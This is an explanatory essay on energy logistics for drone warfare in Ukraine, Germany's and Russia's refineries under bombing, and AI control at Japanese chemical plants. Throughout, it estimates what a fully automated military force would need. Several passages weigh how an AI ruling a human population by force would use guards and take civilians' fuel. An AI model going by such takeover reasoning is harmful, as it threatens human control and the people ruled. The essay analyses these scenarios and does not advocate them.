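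24 Канал's *Без заряду немає зв'язку* (2026) explains that a portable power station does not replace a generator. A 2 kWh station can in theory run a 100-watt load for 20 hours, but charging a row of drone batteries will drain it much faster, and it then needs recharging from the grid, a generator or solar panels.

### Noise, heat and winter

The Honda produces 48 to 57 decibels, about as loud as a conversation, and few people would notice it from a hundred metres away in open country. Its heat is probably more dangerous than its noise, because a drone with a thermal camera can find it on a cold night. At full output the engine burns fuel at a rate of 10 kilowatts and converts 1.8 kilowatts to electricity. The other 8 kilowatts, about as much as four or five electric room heaters produce, warm the exhaust and the ground around the generator.

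A generator at quarter load gives off only 3.5 kilowatts of waste heat, but running it all day gives the enemy more time to spot it. Over 24 hours it releases 84 kWh of heat, compared with about 16 kWh from two hours at full output. Storing the output of a two-hour run in a power station therefore makes a team harder to find and saves petrol.

Solar panels make no noise and little heat, but they work worst in winter, when nights are longest and the trees have lost the leaves that hid the soldiers. In eastern Ukraine, a well-placed panel produces the equivalent of about five hours at full output on a day in June and about one hour in December. A 200-watt folding panel would make 1 kWh a day in summer, enough for a team's small quadcopters, but only 0.2 kWh in winter. In December, a team that needed 2.5 kWh would have to spread about a dozen panels in the open and brush off the snow. In *Operational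 Energy in Mountain Warfare*, a discussion paper for a NATO centre, Praznik recommends combining solar panels with batteries, fuel cells and generators, and planning for the worst weather a unit might face.

Cold also reduces what a battery can deliver. Its internal resistance rises, so its voltage drops under load and the drone has to land with some of the charge unused. An instructor quoted in *Зима на фронті*, a December article by РБК-Україна on winter at the front, gave the example of a drone that flies for about an hour in summer and 40 minutes in winter on the same batteries. If every flight is a third shorter, a team needs 50 percent more flights for the same time in the air. Its electricity use rises by less, because the batteries come back partly full. Most of the extra burden is in the additional battery changes, often done in gloves.

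Charging a cold battery does more harm than flying with one. Below freezing, lithium can build up as metal on one electrode instead of soaking into it, which permanently reduces the battery's capacity and can cause a short circuit and a fire. DJI allows charging only between 5 and 40 °C. In colder weather, soldiers therefore have to warm the batteries first or use a heated charging station such as Strumko's, which its maker says works down to −20 °C.

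Crews that prepare properly can fly in severe cold. Many drones are officially rated to fly only down to about −10 °C, but 24 Канал's *Як мороз та сніг на фронті змінюють війну дронів і наземних роботів* (2026) reported trained crews flying at −28 °C. Some manufacturers add insulation and heating elements to the battery bay. These add weight, and the heating elements use charge, so the drone must carry a smaller warhead or fly a shorter distance.

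### What ten million drones use

Ukraine's whole fleet of small drones uses surprisingly little electricity. President Zelensky said in July that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Suppose that each makes one flight on a 200 watt-hour charge. Then

10,000,000 × 0.2 kWh = 2,000,000 kWh = 2 gigawatt-hours a year.

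Charging ten million drones would take two hours of output from a one-gigawatt power plant, which is roughly the electricity Ukraine uses in ten minutes. Charging twenty million would take four hours of the plant's output.

One flight each is a fair assumption for attack drones, which blow up, but not for reconnaissance drones, which fly repeatedly until they are shot down. If one drone in twenty were reusable and flew 300 times, the total would be 32 gigawatt-hours, or 32 hours of the plant's output. That is sixteen times the one-flight estimate but still tiny for a national grid.

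Making the batteries takes more energy than charging them. A cell factory uses perhaps 40 kWh for every kWh of battery capacity it produces, before counting mining and refining. Two gigawatt-hours of new batteries would need 80 gigawatt-hours, or more than three days of the plant's output. Most of that energy is probably used outside Ukraine. Praznik cites an International Energy Agency estimate that China has about 80 percent of lithium-ion supply chain capacity. An attack drone destroys its battery on its only flight, so a halt in cell imports could ground the fleet long before an electricity shortage did.

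Most of the long-range drones that Ukraine sends into Russia burn petrol. Ukraine was making about 300 a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day they are about 1 percent of the 10 million drones. But if each carried 100 litres, they would take 30,000 litres a day, or about 270,000 kWh of heat, while the battery drones, at one flight each, take about 5,500 kWh of electricity a day. Even so, 30,000 litres fits in a single road tanker, which can reach the launch sites because they are far behind the front.

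Output is growing quickly. The defence ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in the first nine months or so of 2026 as in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Even if total output grew by that much again, the small drones' first charges would take less than eight hours of the plant's output.

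### The last few kilometres

The national total is small, so the hard part must be getting the energy to the launch point. Militarnyi's *Batteries with High Energy Density Created for Drones in Ukraine* gives 200 to 240 watt-hours per kilogram for common cells. At that density, batteries holding the 5,500 kWh used each day would weigh about 25 tonnes. Two lorries could carry them to a single place, but the energy has to reach thousands of small positions along a front of more than a thousand kilometres.

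Russian drones hit the roads to those positions and other supply routes behind the Ukrainian front often enough that the Institute for the Study of War compares the effect to battlefield air interdiction, in which aircraft attack the area just behind the front line to affect the fighting along it. According to Praznik, both armies have responded by dispersing and hiding their fuel and power equipment, charging batteries in places the enemy would not expect, sending smaller guarded convoys and varying their routes.

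A team can bring in charged batteries, or bring in petrol and charge batteries on the spot. A team using 2 to 3 kWh a day needs roughly 9 to 14 kilograms of charged batteries daily, and someone has to carry the empty ones back. The Honda generator weighs 21 kilograms but needs less than 1.5 kilograms of petrol a day if the team runs it at high load to charge a portable power station. Leaving aside the weight of the station, the generator becomes the lighter choice after about two days. If the team really burns 20 to 30 litres of petrol a day, which weigh 15 to 22 kilograms, it would do better to carry charged batteries and leave the generator behind.

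American units face a similar problem, though they have had less practice under fire. At a training exercise in Louisiana in April, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used its light Infantry Squad Vehicles as mobile charging stations, Defense One (2026) reported. According to the U.S. Army's guide to best practices, there is no recognised system for sending charged batteries forward to outposts and drone teams, so units improvise. Styer, Prosko and Molinaro (2025), in *Incorporating Tactical Energy Storage into War Reserves*, wrote that the equipment the United States stores abroad for war includes no battery storage systems. The U.S. military's logistics agency keeps two years' supply of the 53 types of lithium-ion battery in highest demand, but they warned that its battery stocks could meet only a minimum surge, far less than a large war would require.

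### The jobs people still do

Someone has to land or collect the drone, take out the battery, put in a charged one and connect the old one to a charger. If each change takes two minutes, a team making twelve changes a day spends 24 minutes on them. The whole fleet, including the reusable drones, would need about 440,000 changes a day, or 15,000 hours of work. Fewer than 2,000 people working eight-hour days could do all of it if the drones were not spread across thousands of places. Automatic docks can already do this job for some drones.

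Sorting batteries is more awkward than swapping them. The co-founder of a Ukrainian battery company told NV that no single battery suits every drone (*Ukrainian engineers extend drone range to nearly 200 km*). A drone that relays radio signals needs a battery that lasts, while a fast attack drone needs a light one that releases energy quickly. A position with three kinds of drone may have three kinds of battery, each with its own connector and charging voltage, and the wrong charger setting can start a fire. Styer and colleagues count more than 4,000 types of battery in the American logistics system.

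Batteries also wear out. If a team rotates six batteries through twelve charges a day, each goes through 300 cycles in five months, enough for many lithium batteries to lose a noticeable part of their capacity. A Mavic battery has electronics that track its condition, but many attack drones use simple packs of cells taped or shrink-wrapped together. A soldier has to notice when one of these runs hot or drains unusually quickly, and move it where it can't set the dugout on fire. Software could detect a failing battery from its voltage and temperature if every pack had sensors, but a robot would still have to remove it.

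Carrying the batteries to the launch point takes more labour than charging them and exposes the carriers to attack. It is also the job that Ukraine is automating fastest. Kuzio observed in April 2026, in *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO (Part Three)*, that drones overhead have forced Ukraine's army to use ground robots to carry supplies and move the wounded.

### Robots, jammers and radars

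Larger machines and electronic equipment need much more energy than small quadcopters. The figures below are mostly estimates from specifications, explained underneath.

| Load | Power | Energy in a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small quadcopters, 12 flights | 100–150 W in flight | 0.9 kWh |
| Ground robot, 10 km over soft ground | varies with terrain | 1.8 kWh |
| Humanoid robot, 8 hours of work | about 460 W | 3.7 kWh |
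| Jammer in a trench, all day | about 500 W | 12 kWh |
| Patriot air-defence battery, all day | about 100 kW | 2,400 kWh |

The energy use of ground robots is hard to estimate because it depends so much on the surface. A robot that weighs 300 kilograms, including a 100-kilogram load, would use about 0.18 kWh per kilometre on soft ground, assuming that the drag on its wheels is 15 percent of its weight and that its motors and gears waste 30 percent of the battery's energy. A hard road could cut that to a fifth. Frozen ground helps too, and 24 Канал reported that some robots move better in a steady frost than in autumn mud.

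Such a robot could carry 22 kWh of charged batteries, about a company's needs for a day, to a position five kilometres away. The round trip would use energy equal to 8 percent of what it delivered, about the same share as the estimate for a fuel convoy in Iraq, so energy is a minor obstacle to robotic delivery. Mines, drones and mud are more likely to stop the robot, and people currently load and unload it.

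Kyiv Post visited a hidden factory in western Ukraine that makes a battery for these robots. The company's director and two robot operators said the battery would power a robot for a full day in almost any terrain. It has a capacity of 118,000 milliampere-hours and a reported weight of about two kilograms. Those figures are consistent only if the maker measured the capacity at 3.7 volts, the voltage of a single cell, as makers of phone chargers do. The battery would then store 0.44 kWh, enough to drive the robot two or three kilometres over soft ground. At 24 volts, it would store 2.8 kWh, enough for about 16 kilometres, but it would weigh around 13 kilograms. The 24-volt figure seems more likely for a machine that works all day.

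Few measurements of humanoid robots' power use come from outside the companies that build them. Tesla said in 2022 that its Optimus prototype had a 2.3 kWh battery and used about 100 watts sitting still and 500 watts walking briskly. The American company Figure later gave its third model a battery of the same size and a running time of five hours, which implies an average of 460 watts. Neither company tested its robot in winter trench conditions. At that rate, a humanoid that spent eight hours a day changing batteries for a drone team would use 3.7 kWh, about four times as much as the quadcopters it served. Sitting still between flights would reduce this, but a simple charging dock would use far less.

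A trench jammer that draws 500 watts continuously uses 12 kWh a day, as much as four to six drone teams. Strumko's larger station, which stores 16 kWh, can run a command post with jammers and a Starlink terminal for only six to eight hours. Praznik adds that portable anti-drone lasers and some jammers need kilowatts in short bursts, so a unit that plans around its average use may run short of power when it comes under attack.

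Air-defence radars need even more power. An American Patriot missile battery travels with two 150-kilowatt diesel generators for its radar and control station. If these draw an average of 100 kilowatts, they use as much electricity in a day as about a thousand drone teams.

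## Fuel plants under attack: Germany in 1944 and Russia in 2026

American fuel convoys and Ukrainian petrol generators both depend on working refineries. Germany in 1944 and Russia in 2026 had to keep fighting while an enemy bombed many of their fuel plants. German output of aviation fuel fell by 97 percent in five months, and fewer than half of the fighter aircraft built that summer appeared in combat. Russian refineries processed about half as much oil in late November 2026 as at the end of October, but Russia increased its drone and missile strikes on Ukraine during the same weeks.

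### Aviation fuel and aircraft in 1944

Germany had little crude oil, so it made much of its fuel from coal, mostly by reacting the coal with hydrogen under high pressure. All its aviation petrol came from 13 of these synthetic plants and three small new ones, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). The Survey's team of about a thousand civilians and soldiers followed the Allied armies into Germany to inspect plants, collect records and question officials. American bombers first struck the synthetic plants on 12 May 1944 and returned in force after the Normandy landings in June.

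| Month in 1944 | Aviation fuel (tonnes) | Single-engine fighters accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 175,000 | about 1,700 |
| May | about 156,000 | about 1,900 |
| June | about 53,000 | 2,177 |
| July | 30,000 | 2,627 |
| August | 12,000 | 2,779 |
| September | 5,000 | 3,031 |

The Survey gives the fuel figures for April, July and September. The August figure comes from a report to Hitler dated 30 August, reproduced in *Strategic Bombing Campaign Impact on German Oil Production*, a thread on an aviation forum. The fighter figures from June onwards come from *The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. The figures marked "about" are the ones historians usually take from German records.

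By September fuel was the binding constraint. A Messerschmitt 109, the commonest German fighter, held 400 litres, or about 0.29 tonnes. September's output would fill

5,000 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 17,000 tanks,

which is fewer than six for each fighter accepted that month, with nothing for older aircraft, bombers or trainers. The same sum for April gives about 350 fillings per new fighter.

The aircraft figures may be too high. The Survey could not work out what had happened to all the new fighters, and the official history suggests that German officials invented some of them to reassure their superiors. But even if half of September's fighters were invented, there would have been only enough fuel to fill each of the others eleven times.

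Germany used more oil than it produced from May onwards. Its reserves hid the shortage at first but were nearly gone six months later. By the Survey's count, the German air force had only 80 operational aircraft in France to oppose the Normandy landings. Air combat explains this weakness better than the fuel shortage does, since American crews had claimed more than a thousand German fighters a month from January to March, and the first raid on the synthetic plants came only 25 days before the landings. *Oil & War*, a history from Marine Corps University Press, nevertheless calls Germany's air defence the first casualty of the fuel shortage. The raids did weaken the defence in another way, because Germany had called six of its best fighter squadrons home from France to protect the fuel plants.

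The fuel shortage probably did its worst damage in pilot training. Adolf Galland, the general who directed German fighter operations, recalled that new pilots went into combat with 50 to 60 hours of flying time, and that many did not survive three missions. American and British crews had about four times as many hours. *Oil & War* reports that 3,384 German pilots died while learning to fly in 1944.

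Germany also cut the time for running in a new aircraft engine from two hours to half an hour. If an engine burned 300 litres an hour on the test stand, two hours for each fighter built in September would have used about 1,300 tonnes of fuel, a quarter of that month's output.

An automated air force would escape much of this damage because it could copy trained flying software to every new aircraft without burning fuel. It would still need fuel to test its engines, and as much fuel as before for each sortie.

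Some units had only enough fuel to last until the next delivery. A wing of heavy bombers in East Prussia had no reserves, so when Allied fighters destroyed a fuel train, every aircraft stayed on the ground until another delivery came. The bombers returned home in the autumn, and the unit disbanded.

The army also ran short of fuel. Its offensive of December 1944 relied on capturing Allied petrol, and many tank units lost their vehicles when the fuel ran out. Early in 1945 Germany massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula, but they had no petrol and Soviet forces overran them. Because of the shortage, Germany stopped building almost all aircraft in January except jets, which ran on a fuel close to heating oil.

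### Repairing the same plant again and again

Hitler's government put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of the repairs and gave him first claim on materials and labour. He had as many as 350,000 people rebuilding the plants, dispersing them and digging underground replacements. *Oil & War* gives only 12,000 workers for what sounds like much the same programme, but the higher figure is easier to believe because Leuna, the largest plant, took several thousand by itself. Repair and rebuilding under attack therefore took about two and a half times as many people as the whole German fuel industry had at its operating peak in April 1943, when it employed 136,800.

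The Survey followed Leuna from one attack to the next.

| Attack in 1944 | Time until restart | Highest reported output before the next heavy attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | about 10 days | partial |
| 28 May | 6 days | 75 percent of capacity |
| 7 July | 2 days | 53 percent |
| 20 July | 3 days | 35 percent |
| seven attacks, 28 July to 7 October | 7 days after the last | 28 percent |

Six more heavy attacks followed in November and December, and output in January was 15 percent of capacity. The workers restarted the plant every time, usually within days, but output averaged only 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

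A simple model helps to explain why such quick restarts achieved so little. Suppose a plant restarts r days after an attack and then climbs steadily, so that it would reach full output after another c days. If a new attack stops it every T days, before it gets there, its average output as a share of capacity is

(T − r)² ÷ (2 × c × T).

If each attack shuts a fuel plant for 5 days and output then rises steadily to full capacity over 40 days, attacks every 40 days would leave average output at 38 percent of capacity. Attacks every 20 days would leave it at 14 percent. At that faster rate, restarting after 2 days instead of 5 would raise the average to 20 percent, while halving the climb to 20 days would raise it to 28 percent. A repair crew, human or robotic, would therefore gain more by finishing all the repairs sooner than by restarting a half-repaired plant a few days earlier.

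Most of Geilenberg's workers were foreign slave labourers, according to the official history. By 1944 slave workers made up a third of the fuel industry's ordinary workforce. The chemical company IG Farben, which ran most of the synthetic plants, had first recruited workers from western Europe who were free to leave. By October 1942 half of them, about 55,000, had gone home. IG Farben relied more and more on people who could not leave, some of whom lived on 1,000 calories a day or less.

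Many foreign workers still tried to escape, and about a quarter of the 4,914 at IG Farben's Auschwitz site had fled by September 1942. The company decided it needed one guard for every five workers, and it shut plants down on foggy days. A German government survey rated Russian workers' output at 40 to 50 percent of a German's and Polish workers' at 65 to 75 percent.

The German case is better evidence than Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant that coercion can keep an energy industry working for years, even under bombing. The coercion killed a great many people and tied up a large force of guards. An AI that ruled by force would need guards too, though they might be easier to automate than pipefitters.

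### Why fuel failed when ball bearings did not

A year earlier, American bombers had tried to cut off another essential supply, ball bearings. About half of Germany's came from around the town of Schweinfurt, and after a raid in August 1943 output there fell to 35 percent of its previous level. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on the industry had any measurable effect on essential war production. Manufacturers used up stocks, redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearing and moved machines to smaller sites. Machine tools often survived when the buildings around them were destroyed. Aircraft factories recovered in much the same way.

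These remedies worked badly for fuel. Germany had only months of stocks, and most of its engines could not run on anything else. It could not divide a synthetic plant among barns and small workshops, because each plant was one enormous connected system. Moving a plant meant building another, and *Oil & War* cites an American estimate that such plants took ten times as much steel per barrel of petrol as an ordinary American refinery. Germany had finished only a few small underground plants when the war ended.

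The contrast gives only limited support to the idea that energy is harder to protect than other supplies, because the Allies bombed the fuel plants more persistently than the ball-bearing plants. The Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers in the second Schweinfurt raid, in October 1943, and did not attack the town again for four months. By the summer of 1944 the Allies controlled the air and returned to the fuel plants at least every few weeks. They dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944, more than three times the total for all of 1943. Ball-bearing plants might also have failed under such frequent and heavy bombing.

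When Germany lost the fuel plants, it also lost much of its supply of explosives. The same plants were by far the largest producers of synthetic nitrogen, and monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tonnes in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. Germany kept its munitions factories supplied for several months by cutting the share that went to farms as fertiliser, which had been 54 percent. When there was almost no nitrogen left to divert from farms, the factories began to pad out their shells with rock salt.

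### Russian refineries from 2024 to 2026

Ukraine began regular drone attacks on Russian refineries in January 2024. Reuters calculated that the attacks had shut down about 14 percent of the country's refining capacity by the end of March, and Russia restricted petrol exports. Many of the damaged plants were working again by the summer. A heavier campaign began in August 2025 and caused fuel queues and rationing in several regions. But Russia used idle capacity and repaired many units quickly, so the amount of oil it refined over the year fell by only a few percent.

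The 2026 attacks did much more damage. By late June drones had hit nearly every major refinery, and in August 59 regions were rationing fuel, according to earlier reports linked from Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026). President Trump announced an energy ceasefire on 11 October. Neither Russia nor Ukraine acknowledged agreeing to it, but Ukraine's strikes eased for about two weeks. At the end of October Russian refineries were processing over 700,000 tonnes of crude a day, about three-quarters of their capacity of 930,000.

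Ukraine then resumed almost daily attacks. Two industry sources told Reuters that by 18 November refineries were processing around 400,000 tonnes a day, or about 3 million barrels, and that the attacks had disrupted or halted work at 15 of the 35 major refineries. The Jerusalem Post published the Reuters report as *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*.

The consultancy Rystad Energy estimated Russian oil refining at 2.6 to 2.7 million barrels a day on 23 November, which Bloomberg reported as the lowest level in more than 20 years, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (2026). Kpler, a firm that tracks commodity shipments, estimated an average of 3.2 million barrels a day for November, down from 4.2 million in October. This was the latest monthly estimate at the start of December. Bloomberg published Kpler's figures,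 and RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels* repeated them.

These estimates look inconsistent at first, because Reuters' sources also said that the November average was still above 500,000 tonnes a day, or about 3.7 million barrels. But they were speaking on the 18th, before the worst of it. If the first 18 days averaged 500,000 tonnes and the last 12 ran at Rystad's level, about 360,000 tonnes, the monthly average is

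(18 × 500,000 + 12 × 360,000) ÷ 30 = 444,000 tonnes a day,

or 3.25 million barrels, almost exactly Kpler's figure.

UNITED24 Media's *Russia Tries to Keep Fuel Flowing* reported a claim by Ukraine's military intelligence service that 15 of Russia's 38 key refineries were offline and that refining had fallen by 55.4 percent since January. The claim does not differ wildly from the other estimates, but the decimal point suggests more precision than anyone outside Russia is likely to have, because Russia classifies nearly all its oil data. Rystad has to work from satellite images, tanker movements, crude supply chains and industry contacts.

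### Why the Russian army still has fuel

Russia's forces probably need only a small share of the fuel its refineries make. Russia does not publish how much they use, but suppose it is 200,000 barrels a day, as much as the whole American military used in 2022, and that all of it is diesel. Russian refineries turn about a third of their crude into diesel, so the forces would need

200,000 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 600,000 barrels of crude a day.

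Russian refining would have to fall to about a ninth of its level at the end of October before the forces would run short even if they took all the diesel. At Rystad's low point, the refineries were still processing more than four times that amount. German aviation fuel production had fallen to less than a ninth of its earlier level by August 1944, and the German air force had needed nearly all of it even before the fall.

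In practice the Russian government could not give the army all the country's fuel. Farmers need diesel for the harvest, and the lorries that supply arms factories need it too. But the government can cut a lot of other consumption first.

Exports are the easiest to cut. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia was the world's second-largest exporter of diesel and sold roughly two-fifths of its output abroad. For most of November, diesel production was more than 35 percent below the same period in 2023, according to Bloomberg's source. Ending exports could have made up most of that loss, so part of the shortage resulted from a political choice. Russia kept shipping some diesel abroad under an agreement with Trump, which made shortages at home worse, according to Meduza's *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the agency's reporting. At least three tankers bound for the United States turned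 around, apparently because nobody would buy the cargo.

RBC-Ukraine reported that Russian petrol production fell by about a third and that the shortfall reached a record 389,000 barrels a day. Russia never exported much petrol, so motorists bore most of the shortfall, and some regions began limiting sales again in early November.

The Russian army depends less on petrol because its tanks and most of its heavy lorries burn diesel. Its motorcycles, small generators and long-range attack drones need petrol, but not much. If Russia launched 1,000 drones a day with 100 litres in each, they would use about 630 barrels a day, or 0.1% of the petrol it was still making.

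Russia can also import fuel. In November it received about 106,000 barrels a day of motor fuel by sea, including 47,000 of diesel and similar fuels. That is small for a country of Russia's size, but if the armed forces use 200,000 barrels a day, those 47,000 barrels would cover almost a quarter of it. Germany had no such option in 1944. Its one big foreign source was Romania, and Soviet troops occupied the Romanian oilfields in August.

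Little public evidence shows that the strikes on refineries have left Russian units at the front short of fuel. The increase in Russia's drone and missile attacks in November is only weak evidence that they had not run short, because such weapons use little fuel. Commanders also have good reason to hide a shortage. Russian columns did run out of fuel on the roads north of Kyiv in early 2022, when the refineries were intact but tanker lorries could not reach the columns.

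Russia's army could still run short of fuel, even if no shortage is visible after weeks of heavy losses. Germany's stocks delayed the worst of its shortage for about half a year, and Russia's military reserves are secret. But Germany was draining its stocks with almost no new aviation fuel coming in, while Russia still makes far more diesel than its army is likely to burn. The army's reserves therefore need not shrink if civilians go without.

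The strikes may harm Russia's finances more than its tanks. Even the financial loss is only partial, because Russia can export the crude it cannot refine, though usually for less than the finished fuel would sell for.

### How long a modern refinery takes to repair

The October lull gives a rough idea of how fast Russian crews repair refineries. Reuters' sources said that refineries processed an average of more than 500,000 tonnes a day from 1 to 18 November, 5 to 10 percent less than in September and October, which implies an average of about 550,000 for those months. By the end of October they were processing over 700,000. Two or three quieter weeks therefore added about 150,000 tonnes a day, or more than a quarter. Some of the increase probably came from restarting undamaged units that had been shut down as a precaution or because a neighbouring unit was damaged. The New Voice of Ukraine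 also noted that some plants resumed work quickly after an attack.

How long a repair takes depends mostly on what has broken. Crews can usually replace burnt cables, small pumps and pipework in days or weeks. Welders can patch a distillation column in a few weeks if fragments have pierced it but its shell is otherwise sound. A new column takes several months to build and install. Large compressors and the thick-walled reactors that crack heavy oil can take a year or more to replace, because only a few firms make them, each one to order.

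An accident at Lukoil's refinery near Nizhny Novgorod in January 2024 showed how much imported equipment matters. The accident, which did not involve drones, stopped one of the units that turn heavy oil into petrol. The unit used technology from the American firm UOP, which had left Russia after the invasion. Reuters reported that Lukoil struggled to find anyone else who could fix it, and the unit was out of action for months.

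Saudi Arabia recovered quickly after drones and missiles hit its oil-processing plants at Abqaiq and Khurais in September 2019. The attack cut the country's oil output by about half, but the state oil company restored most of the lost output within about two weeks. The company had spare equipment and plenty of money, and it could hire contractors from anywhere in the world. The plants remove gas and water from crude, which is simpler than refining, and nobody attacked them again during the repairs.

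Skilled labour may be a tighter limit than parts. After a fire, inspectors have to find out which steel has lost its strength, often by testing it piece by piece. Then the plant needs scaffolders, crane crews, welders qualified for high-pressure pipe, electricians, and technicians who can reconnect and calibrate thousands of instruments. Most refineries hire these workers from contractors that specialize in turnarounds, which are planned maintenance shutdowns. A large turnaround can need 2,000 workers. If each of the 15 disrupted Russian refineries needed that many at the same time, the total would be 30,000.

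### What a force without people would need

The number of robots needed looks manageable. Thirty thousand people working 60 hours a week put in 1.8 million hours. About 13,000 robots could do the same work if each ran 140 hours a week at a human pace, or 26,000 at half that pace. Matching Geilenberg's 350,000 workers would take 150,000 robots at a human pace. A recent humanoid seems to use 460 watts, so those 150,000 robots would draw about 70 megawatts while working, which is too little for energy to be the limiting factor.

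Repairing a bombed refinery is much harder for robots than routine work, which they can practise on equipment that looks the same every time. The damaged plant no longer matches its drawings. Beams hang loose, tanks hold unknown amounts of fuel and gas, and the valve that should isolate a leak may be under rubble. People inspect the damage and improvise. Robots that could assemble drones all day might fail completely at these repairs, and the force would not find out how well they could do them until an attack came.

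An automated force would also need spare parts for its refineries. It could store columns, pumps and compressors in advance, but that would tie up a great deal of steel, and the store could be attacked. To make the parts as it needed them, it would have to automate the heavy forges and machine shops that supply refineries. Russia has had a large engineering industry for generations and still depends on imports for some of this equipment.

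An automated force that ruled a human population could take fuel from motorists, as Russia does now, and keep fighting when refineries produced a fraction of their normal output. A force without a human population would have to cut its own mining, manufacturing or computing instead. Some of that work could wait, but the force could not stop making weapons and spare parts for long. It might build several times as many refineries as it needed, but its robots would then have to maintain and defend them all.

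## Refineries run by software

An automated force would need robots that could repair bombed refineries, and it would also have to keep undamaged ones running. Software already does much of the work of running a refinery. Since 2022, AI at a few working plants has also taken over valves that ordinary automation could not control. People still walk around the plants, test their products and carry out planned maintenance shutdowns.

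### What each unit does

A refinery consists of separate plants, called units, which pass oil to each other day and night.

| Unit | What it does | A job people do there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desalter | Washes salt out of the crude with water | Check the waste water for oil |
| Crude furnace and column | Heats the crude to about 360 °C and separates it into petrol ingredients, jet fuel, diesel and a heavy residue | Look at the burner flames and adjust them |
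| Vacuum column | Distils the residue again at low pressure, so that it boils before it breaks down | Clean filters and switch pumps |
| Catalytic cracker | Breaks heavy oil into petrol and gases with a hot powdered catalyst | Add fresh catalyst |
| Reformer | Raises the octane of petrol ingredients and gives off hydrogen | Take samples |
| Hydrotreaters and hydrocracker | Use hydrogen to remove sulphur, or to break heavy oil into jet fuel and diesel | Replace spent catalyst every few years |
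| Coker | Bakes the heaviest residue into lighter oils and solid coke | Empty a drum about once a day |
| Tank farm | Stores and blends the products | Drain water from the tanks |

An army could manage with far fewer processing units. Much of the jet fuel and diesel comes straight from the crude column, and military engines can tolerate more sulphur. The standard American military jet fuel, which most army vehicles can also burn, may contain 0.3 percent sulphur, 200 times the limit for American road diesel. A plant with little more than a desalter, a furnace and a column might turn a third of its crude into usable fuel, compared with about 40 percent for a full American refinery. The force would have to burn, store or dump the rest, but it would have no cracker or coker to look after.

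Board operators watch one or more units from the control room. Field operators patrol the units, read gauges that are not connected to the control room, and open and close valves by hand. Both groups work in shifts around the clock.

Laboratory analysts check properties such as the freezing point of jet fuel against each product's specification. Between tests, software can estimate some of these properties from the temperatures and pressures in the refining unit. *Supporting Refinery Operation with Digital Technologies*, a page by Japan's largest refiner, ENEOS, describes these "soft sensors" among other projects. The estimates drift as equipment ages, so someone still has to compare them with real samples.

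Maintenance crews include mechanics, electricians, welders and instrument technicians. They fix what breaks from day to day, and contractors join them for the big overhauls.

### Ordinary control and AI control

Most automatic control in a refinery keeps a measurement at a value that someone else has chosen. Suppose that crude should leave the furnace at 360 °C but is at 355 °C. A controller adjusts the fuel valve by adding up three corrections, one for the present error, one for the error that has built up over time, and one for how fast the error is changing. If the error has built up to 8 degree-minutes and is shrinking by 1 °C a minute, a plausible controller would open the valve by

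0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.3 percentage points.

It repeats the calculation every second or so. Engineers call this PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative.

Advanced process control adjusts the target values of many of these loops together, using a mathematical model of the unit to predict how it will respond. Refineries have used software to set target values this way since the 1970s.

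Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, described the limits of both methods when it announced its first AI trial. PID control works poorly when several disturbances happen at once, and advanced process control works poorly when liquids vaporise suddenly or when the feed or the machinery changes a lot. Even on an automated unit, experienced operators sometimes have to switch off the automation and run the unit by hand, for example when rain suddenly cools the equipment. By one industry estimate, up to 30 percent of control loops run in manual mode.

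Yokogawa's AI uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. For a distillation column, the reward might fall when the liquid level moves away from its target or steam use rises. Engineers can train the software on a simulator, where its early mistakes do no damage.

### Thirty-five days in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR tested this on a column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The column separates substances with similar boiling points, using waste heat as well as steam. Before the test, operators set two valves by hand to keep the liquid level steady while using as much of the waste heat as possible, because the plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with its existing systems.

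The companies built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the AI on it. They checked the controller against past records and live data, and had operators type in the valve positions it suggested. They connected it to the valves only after these tests. The controller ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and the product was good enough to ship. The plant's existing emergency systems stayed in place.

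Yokogawa said that people only had to monitor the system. But according to its later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, which includes interviews at the plant, operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could have gone back to the old way of working if something had gone wrong.

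The plant formally adopted the system after almost a year of use. By then the plant belonged to ENEOS Materials, part of the same group as the refiner. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system kept control stable as outdoor temperatures changed by about 40 °C, and cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40 percent.

It also reported that the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. That would be useful for an automated force, whose plants would change after every repair. But according to the later account, a new version of the model went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown, which weakens the evidence that the same model could be kept.

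### From one column to a crude unit

ENEOS and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks ran the most relevant trial for fuel at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery. They also started with butadiene. Their AI system ran an extraction unit for two days (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant*, 2021) and then continuously from January 2023. The 2023 system monitored 13 key measurements and adjusted nine valves (Preferred Networks, 2023).

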